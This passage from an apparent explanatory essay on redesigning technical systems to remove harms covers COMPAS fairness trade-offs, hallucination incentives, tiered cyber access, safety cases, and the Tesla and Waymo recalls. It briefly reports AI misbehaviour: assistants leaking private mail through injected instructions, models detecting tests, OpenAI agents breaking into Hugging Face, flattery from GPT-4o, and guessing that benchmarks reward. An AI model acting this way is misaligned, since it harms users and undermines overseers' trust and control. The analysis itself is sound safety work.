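In this model, a measure is harmful if it merely delays failure or if it prevents failure half the time, but worthwhile if it prevents failure nine times out of ten.

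Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, because fallible people have to implement every measure and safety requires a precision that causing damage doesn't. This is a serious problem for safeguards, but a weaker objection to removing a system's access to something, because that takes little precision. People can still get it wrong, as happened with Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, which were supposed to have no internet connection.

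Another reply is to accept that AI will fail but limit the damage. In the model, a measure that capped the harm at 3 units would help no matter when the failure came. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation is just as hard to perfect, and that it might make the time of failure less predictable. If failure came in year 2 or year 8 with equal probability, instead of always in year 5, the average year would be the same but the expected harm would rise from 25 to

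$$\frac{2^2 + 8^2}{2} = 34$$

They do concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, like handles fixed to the rock.

In a third group of replies, critics argue that people might learn from the first failure, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues respond with their climbing analogy: if safety measures make each climb worse, they make a series of climbs worse too. This assumes that people climb in much the same way after a fall, but the critics' point is that people might learn to climb differently. Cappelen and colleagues have a stronger argument when they add that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. AECL, for example, took six overdoses to learn enough to correct its machine.

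The third premise seems the most doubtful for many of these redesigns. Chalk helps a climber go higher, but removing an assistant's send function or a model's internet access postpones failure while limiting what the system can do. Such a fix could still make AI more powerful indirectly, because AI that seems safe may attract more money and develop faster, as Cappelen and colleagues point out. The argument applies best to fixes that reassure people without removing the hazard. AECL's new switch was much like chalk in this respect, since hospitals kept using the machine with more confidence even though its software was still faulty.

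### Removed causes and blocked symptoms

If developers can reproduce the original failure at will, that is a good sign that their fix addresses its cause. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist practised typing until he could trigger the fault whenever he wanted, and the cause soon became clear. AECL could not reproduce the failure after the Hamilton overdose, so a few months without incident with the new switch were no evidence that the old one had been to blame.

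Another sign that a harm may return is that the fix depends heavily on the details of the last incident. Correcting the editing fault could prevent only overdoses that began with a quick edit. A working hardware check on the turntable would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose as well, even if nobody had known about the counter.

If the failures that remain after a fix closely resemble the old one, as the new rings in Go did, they probably share a cause that the fix missed. A developer can also check a ban by lifting it in a test environment. If the complaint assistant immediately goes back to closing complaints unread, the ban was the only thing stopping it, and the next loophole will probably have the same effect as lifting the ban.

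When a system faces attackers, developers learn more from how hard it is to find a new attack than from how often the old one succeeds. Training KataGo on hand-written positions reduced the original opponent's win rate to zero, but a newly trained opponent could still beat the program.

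## Harms that no single design removes

Some harms remain even when engineers make no mistakes, because people want conflicting things from a system. Few of these harms would occur under every possible design, since a developer can usually avoid one by removing the function behind it. For example, an email assistant that can't read invoices will never misquote one. More often, no design avoids the harm while keeping every benefit, so somebody has to decide what to give up.

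### Error rates that cannot all match

Some American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied one of these products, COMPAS. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of those labelled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

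Both claims can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the connection from an identity that holds for any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

- $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
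- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in two groups, but 50% of the first group reoffends and only 30% of the second. Their false-positive rates are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.6 = 40\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.6 \approx 17\%$$

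Counting people gives the same result. In a first group of 1,000, 500 people reoffend and the software labels 300 of them high-risk. If 60% of the people with the label reoffend, another 200 have it wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who don't reoffend. In a second group of 1,000, 300 people reoffend and the software labels 180 of them high-risk. It also wrongly labels 120 people, about 17% of the 700 who don't reoffend.

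In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate had been equal across the two groups, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual gap was larger because the false-negative rates also differed.

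The conflict also arises for software that gives a percentage instead of a label. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. A score of 30% should mean that, in each group, 30% of the people who receive it reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

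Developers can still choose which rates to equalise. In the example, they could match the error rates by giving 160 more of the second group's non-reoffenders a high-risk label. The false-positive rate would then be 40% in both groups, but only 39% of the people with the label in the second group (180 of 460) would reoffend. This would leave 160 people worse off without helping anyone in the first group. Developers could instead require a higher score for the label in the first group, which would spare some people who wouldn't reoffend but miss more of those who would.

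Greater accuracy reduces the problem. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false-positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 4%. The gap would fall from 23 percentage points to 6, although the first group's rate would still be more than twice the second's.

The base rates may also be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, but some people commit crimes without being caught. If police arrest members of one group more readily, the recorded base rates will exaggerate any real difference. A better target could then reduce the conflict, as it reduced bias in the health-care algorithm, but courts would probably struggle to find reliable records of crimes that led to no arrest.

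Courts can also change what the label leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone with a high-risk label gets a longer sentence. The average difference between two groups is the added time multiplied by the difference in how often they get the label. If the label adds 12 months, non-reoffenders in the first group of the example will serve

$$12 \times (0.400 - 0.171) \approx 2.7 \text{ months}$$

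longer, on average, than those in the second. If it adds one month, the difference is about a week. Some federal courts use a risk score to decide who gets support to avoid reoffending. A false positive may then give someone help they didn't need, and the more serious mistake is to miss a person who did. The identity still holds, but unequal false-positive rates do much less harm.

### Guessing or declining to answer

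Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, agree only for base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

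1. A base model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Anyone can use these probabilities to sort answers into valid and invalid ones, by accepting those above a certain threshold.
2. Test this method on a mixture, half of it valid answers and half random errors. It will often fail on facts that follow no pattern and that the training text doesn't contain, such as an unknown person's birthday.
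3. A model whose probabilities can't separate valid answers from errors will also produce errors when it writes.

They prove that

$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question, and $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the sorting method misclassifies 10% of answers and $\delta$ is zero, the model's error rate is at least

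$$2 \times 0.1 - \frac{2}{364} \approx 19.5\%$$

Pre-training keeps the mismatch $\delta$ small, because correcting it reduces the model's prediction error. We can therefore expect base models to make errors even if their training text contains none.

The researchers also show how to forecast the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once indicates how many birthdays the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times.

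Better models can avoid other kinds of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that does arithmetic with a calculator, answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, this program never hallucinates, but it is much less useful than a chatbot. Its $\delta$ is large, so the theorem doesn't require it to make errors.

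Claims that hallucination is inevitable also depend on how researchers define it. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala didn't account for truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A proof that hallucination in this sense is unavoidable wouldn't show that a model has to produce false statements.

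Developers can use post-training to teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess could be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average.

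They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $c$ can then expect

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

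Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Decline when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Declining to answer removes all 30 false statements but also loses 10 correct answers. The usual score reflects only the lost answers. An email assistant's user might gladly accept that trade for questions about whom to pay and how much, but perhaps not for questions about where to have lunch.

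In practice, a model is more sure of some answers than others. If it answers whenever it is at least 75% sure, it will still make some errors. A higher threshold will prevent more of them but also withhold more useful answers. The model's confidence also needs to match how often it is right, and OpenAI's data on GPT-4 suggest that post-training can weaken that match. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

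Kalai and colleagues make a good case that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing, but they don't report an experiment in which different scoring made models more honest. They think adding a few more hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but models still have an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. But developers may not have to wait for the benchmarks to change. In Anthropic's automated-researcher study, training reduced hallucination in small models, at least on the study's own tests.

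### The same output for different purposes

Even a true and well-written answer can cause harm, depending on who uses it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is therefore usually a mistake to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that gets someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. An honest manager might need the same email, so the only way a developer could be sure that the model never helps with phishing is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

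Suppose 1,000 people ask for such an email in the same words, and 10 of them are criminals. A model that always complies helps 990 honest people and 10 criminals. If it complies half the time, it helps about 495 and 5. Training can change how often the model complies, but it can't improve the ratio of 99 honest people to each criminal, because the requests are identical. Improving the ratio requires information from outside the request. For example, an identity check might admit 900 of the honest people and one of the criminals. The ratio would improve to 900 to 1, but 90 honest people would lose access.

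Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. They also point out that someone can spread disinformation by adding misleading context to accurate news summaries. They recommend putting most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, where the harm occurs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor accounts, since hundreds of queries reveal more about a person's purpose than one does.

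Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image has agreed. The only sure way to avoid making such images is to refuse all intimate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a worthwhile trade-off that many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A design that avoids the harm exists in both cases, but people would miss help with emails more than they would miss intimate images.

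Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that intervening in the model sometimes makes sense, as does intervening in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right. Data filtering, for instance, works on specialised knowledge about dangerous viruses but not on the general laboratory skills that biologists need, so the choice of where to intervene depends on how much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge. Filtering would also deny that knowledge to vaccine researchers who need it.

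### Access that depends on the user

If an ability is useful to some people but dangerous in the hands of others, a developer can give it only to some people. OpenAI did this in 2026 with advanced cybersecurity functions. Finding a flaw in a company's software and writing code to exploit it may be a crime or part of a security tester's job. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* therefore defines the abuse of dual-use techniques by the user's intent and authorisation.

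In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders, into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen other customers' requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

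OpenAI measured how often its models completed sensitive requests, such as finding a way around a login. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives the company's results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
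| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused. The large increase came from using a differently trained model. This supports Cullen's position, since OpenAI needed both training to set what each model would do and identity checks to decide who could use which model.

The restrictions became more important with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserved the most advanced functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. According to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Astra avec de nouveaux garde-fous contre les usages malveillants*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests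 for malicious help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement may not apply to requests that look the same whether an attacker or a defender sends them.

OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Defenders had already been unable to use frontier models when responding to the attack on Hugging Face in July, a security company's employee told Infosecurity Magazine. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed this problem.

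Removing these functions for everyone would sacrifice large benefits. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. These have since been fixed, but an attacker with the same model might have found them first.

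Restricting access works only while the company controls every copy of the model. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If such models become as capable as the restricted ones, the restrictions will mostly affect people who obey them. Criminals might also steal an approved user's account, or the user might commit crimes with it, so OpenAI still monitors those accounts.

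An identity check also doesn't help when a trustworthy user runs an untrustworthy model. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and had reduced their refusals to test them. No access rule would have stopped OpenAI from using its own models. The company later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set for each task, partly by using a simulation of the incident.

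## Showing that a redesign has worked

A customer might ask how OpenAI knows that its training of GPT-6 Cyber worked. Companies in older industries answer such questions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, evidence such as test results and design documents, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers sometimes skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a framework for AI that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Test results can support that claim only if the argument explains why real attackers would do no better than the testers.

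### Two safety cases for the email assistant

A developer who removed the email assistant's permission to send email can claim only that it no longer leaks private data by sending email, because data might still leave by another route. If they instead retrained the model to ignore strangers' instructions, they can claim only a low rate of leaks, not zero.

| | After removing the send permission | After retraining the model |
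|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant cannot leak private data in email that it sends | The assistant leaks private data in at most 3 of every 10,000 sessions |
| Argument | The mail service rejects any attempt to send by a program without permission, and the assistant has no permission | The model leaked nothing in 10,000 test sessions, these resemble real sessions, and the model behaves the same way in both |
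| Evidence | The permission settings, the service's access rules, a list of the assistant's other tools, and one rejected attempt to send | The test records, a comparison of test messages with real mail, and reports from users after release |

An engineer can check the first argument without knowing anything about the model, because the mail service rejects the attempt whatever the model writes. The evidence includes one test, which only confirms that the installed settings match the documents. Repeating it ten thousand times would add little, because the service applies the same rule every time.

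The first argument can still be wrong. For example, if the assistant can create calendar events, it might put private text into an invitation that the calendar emails to a stranger. But the developer can look for such gaps by checking the assistant's tools one by one.

The developer can't inspect a retrained model in this way, so they have to sample its behaviour and argue that the sample is representative. This is hard to show when attackers change their methods and some models detect when they are being tested.

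### What a clean record proves

Suppose each session has the same chance $p$ of a leak, whatever happens in the others. The chance of $n$ sessions without a leak is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on $p$ by asking at what value this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the old version of the assistant ran a million sessions without a leak, its leak rate is therefore at most about 3 in a million. If the retrained version has run only ten thousand without a leak, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, with one task per session, the old version could leak up to 30 times a day and the new one up to 3,000 times. The new version may well be safer, but the developer has only a hundredth as much evidence of its safety.

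The bound also depends on somebody noticing every leak. If half of all leaks go unnoticed, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Most sessions also don't test the assistant's resistance to attack. If one session in a thousand contains a hostile message, a million sessions without a leak include a thousand attacks, so 3 in every 1,000 attacks could still succeed. An attacker who sends more hostile messages would then raise the leak rate without any change in the assistant.

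Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record implies about the future. They found that someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should expect only about even odds that it will run without failure for as long again. For separate sessions, if every failure rate seems equally likely at first, the chance that the next $m$ sessions are clean after $n$ clean ones is

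$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After ten thousand sessions without the harm, the chance that the next ten thousand will also be free of it is about 50%. The chance that a day with ten million sessions will be free of it is only about 0.1%.

This starting assumption is too pessimistic for most systems, because few developers would think a 90% leak rate as likely as a tiny one. It also assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero. A developer who thinks the rate might be zero needs evidence other than testing, such as an inspection of the assistant's permissions. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, including good engineering practice, helped but could not make up for the limits of testing in the most critical software.

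Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). People in the United States drive about 100 million miles for every 1.09 deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

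The driverless-taxi company Waymo has a much larger fleet, which drove about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). But Waymo also updates its software, and a version that the whole fleet used for nine weeks would cover only about 18 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the company could only conclude that the rate was below about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is some 15 times the human rate. To support a stronger claim, it has to include miles that its cars drove with earlier versions.

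### When old evidence still counts

Sometimes a developer can justify this. Suppose engineers change only the code that opens attachments, which the assistant uses in 1% of sessions. The old version's million clean sessions still bound leaks from all the other sessions at 3 in a million. The engineers then run 10,000 tests with attachments and find no leaks, so the leak rate in such sessions is at most 3 in 10,000. Since these are 1% of all sessions, they add at most

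$$0.01 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} = \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The new version's total is therefore at most about 6 in a million, though the confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%. Ten thousand well-chosen tests have provided almost as much assurance as the earlier million sessions did.

This works only if the other 99% of sessions don't depend on the changed code. In ordinary software, engineers can often show that they don't by tracing which parts of the program use that code. They can't do the same after retraining a model, because any of its weights may have changed.

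Giving the old and new models the same 10,000 messages and comparing the results gives no better bound than testing the new model alone. Even if all the results match, the models could still differ in 3 of every 10,000 sessions, and each difference could be a leak.

A better option is to replay a million recorded sessions with the new model, which costs far less than repeating an airliner's test flights. But the developer would have to keep a million sessions of private mail, and the recordings don't include responses to anything the new model does differently. Attackers will also have changed their methods since the sessions were recorded.

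Old evidence counts in full only if three things stay the same: the part of the system that produces the behaviour, what that part receives from other parts, and how people use the system. Airliner manufacturers meet these conditions fairly well because, as Downer argues, their designs change little.

### Tesla's warnings to drivers

Evidence from use can also show that a remedy is inadequate. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, had investigated roughly 1,000 crashes over two years. The agency found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to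 misuse. Tesla disagreed with the findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), but agreed to update the software. The remedy included suspending drivers from Autosteer, the steering function, if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. By then, at least 20 cars with the update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The count alone doesn't show that the update failed, because it isn't a rate, and a partly successful remedy would still leave some crashes. NHTSA's own test was more informative. With the camera obscured, the agency could find no difference between cars with and without the update in how soon they began warning the driver. Owners also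 had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is good evidence that the cars received the software, but not that their drivers became more attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, so its inquiry was probably still open in late 2026.

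### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

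The feature was old, but its inputs had changed, so the more than 100 million miles that Waymo's fleet had driven by July were no longer good evidence of how the feature would behave. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened earlier, given how far the fleet had driven, but Waymo said the behaviour began with the August release.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet, although some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that by January 2026, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, including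 at least four since the update.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. Waymo could have completely removed the fault described in its recall report without preventing this incident. A safety case showing that cars no longer drive on to avoid blocking a bus would therefore not show that they stay stopped.

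Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another violation on 25 March. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The agency had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The inquiry had just begun, and NHTSA had not concluded that the remedy failed.

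Even if most incidents came after the update, the rate may have fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 15 in the ten months after it. The later period would have 60% of the incidents, but the monthly rate would have dropped from 5 to 1.5. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so nobody outside the agency and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures.

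Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car is cited only if somebody reports it. The company could provide stronger evidence by checking its own recordings of every encounter with a stopped school bus. If the fleet had 3,000 of these encounters a week, 20 weeks without a violation would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 60,000, or 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the fleet would still pass a stopped bus about once every seven weeks.

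Waymo has responded to other faults by restricting where its cars go, which is easier to check. In 2026, it limited freeway driving while engineers looked for the causes of a problem there, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026). To keep cars from driving into standing water, it tightened its limits on operating in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. If Waymo had agreed, the district could have checked compliance from the times and places of the cars' trips.

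### Arguments written to confirm safety

A company that writes a safety case for its own product usually hopes to find the product safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had missed key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the case became paperwork. The 30-year record also did not fully cover the refuelling system, which engineers had added long after the aircraft entered service.

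Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method has a general weakness, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. In the email case, a developer trying to confirm the claim might collect only the permission settings, while one trying to refute it would look for another way for information to leave the mailbox and might think of the calendar invitation. Leveson also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases made systems safer.

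The *Nimrod Review* proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They therefore object when frontier AI researchers recommend risk cases alongside safety cases, especially since risk cases were originally meant to replace them. This objection seems weak because, whatever the original purpose, a reviewer could learn a lot from reading the best argument that a system is dangerous next to the developer's argument that it isn't.

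Their main criticism is more persuasive. They find that most safety cases for frontier AI concern only the decision to release a model, and that developers write them when the model is finished. The developers argue, roughly, that they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find enough to worry about. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They record each hazard, try to eliminate it, reduce the risk if they can't, and name someone who accepts what remains. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout their development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

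Engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade will affect an engine, but AI developers often don't know how a change in training will affect a model. A careful record of training decisions is therefore weaker evidence than a careful record of engine design, and AI developers have to rely more on tests. The record is still useful, for example because Anthropic could later connect its removal of certain exercises with Mythos 5's misalignment, since it knew what it had removed and why.

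Feakins and colleagues also think many of these cases define harm too narrowly. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude a leaked medical letter. Under that definition, a model with a badly specified goal might count as a hazard in one product but not in another, depending on how much damage somebody expects.

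Their own example shows how easily developers can settle for less than elimination in a safety case. They trace a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its training text, say that developers can't completely remove this source because there is so much text, and move on to training the model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed much of the knowledge of one of these subjects from small models by filtering the training text. A reviewer should expect a developer to explain why filtering would not work for their model.

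### Updating the case after each change

A safety case can become outdated as soon as the system changes. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed linking the parts of a case to data from the running system, so that people can see when a claim is no longer supported. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*.

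A program could check every hour that the email assistant still lacks permission to send. If a colleague restored the permission, the program would mark the claim as unsupported. Retraining the model would not affect that claim, but it would mean replacing every test result in the other case. If Waymo had recorded a similar link between the feature that avoided blocking buses and the predictions it used, engineers would have known in August 2025 to test the feature again. But software can check only recorded links, and few people would have thought to record that one.

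A safety case is harder to write for a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call safety cases for training runs an aspiration, which presumably means that a run can start without one. In August, the company had delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run to collect some of the evidence that such a case would need. It trained and tested at a smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Engineers can inspect the barriers that should keep a model in training off the internet, but to support claims about what the model will try to do, they have to rely on earlier or smaller models and argue that the results will hold for a larger one with different weights.

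## Redesigns that are possible but not made

Developers who wait for good evidence of a harm may find that the system has become hard to change in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, other products, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma explains why some removable harms occur, but not why a company leaves in place a hazard that it knows about and can still remove.

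### Changing a design early or late

Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, cite a 2002 American government report that put the cost of correcting a software error after release at 30 times the cost during design. The figure is old and concerns ordinary software, but it shows how the price of delay affects how good a forecast has to be. Suppose a change costs $C$ now and $kC$ later, $p$ is the chance that the hazard is real, and $H$ is the cost of the harm that a real hazard would do before the later change. Changing the design now is cheaper on average if

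$$C < p\,(kC + H)$$

If a late change costs 30 times as much as an early one ($k = 30$) and no harm happens in the meantime, an early change is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that it will be needed exceeds 1/30, so a 4% chance is enough. If a late change costs no more than an early one, it is better to wait, unless people would suffer enough harm in the meantime to justify acting early.

A developer can quickly change a released AI model that runs on the developer's own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and finished in about a day. It could do this quickly because it had kept the earlier version. Training a new version that keeps an update's improvements without its faults takes much longer.

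Users can also make a hosted model hard to change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Replacing the model was technically easy, but the objections made it difficult, as in the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is already widely used.

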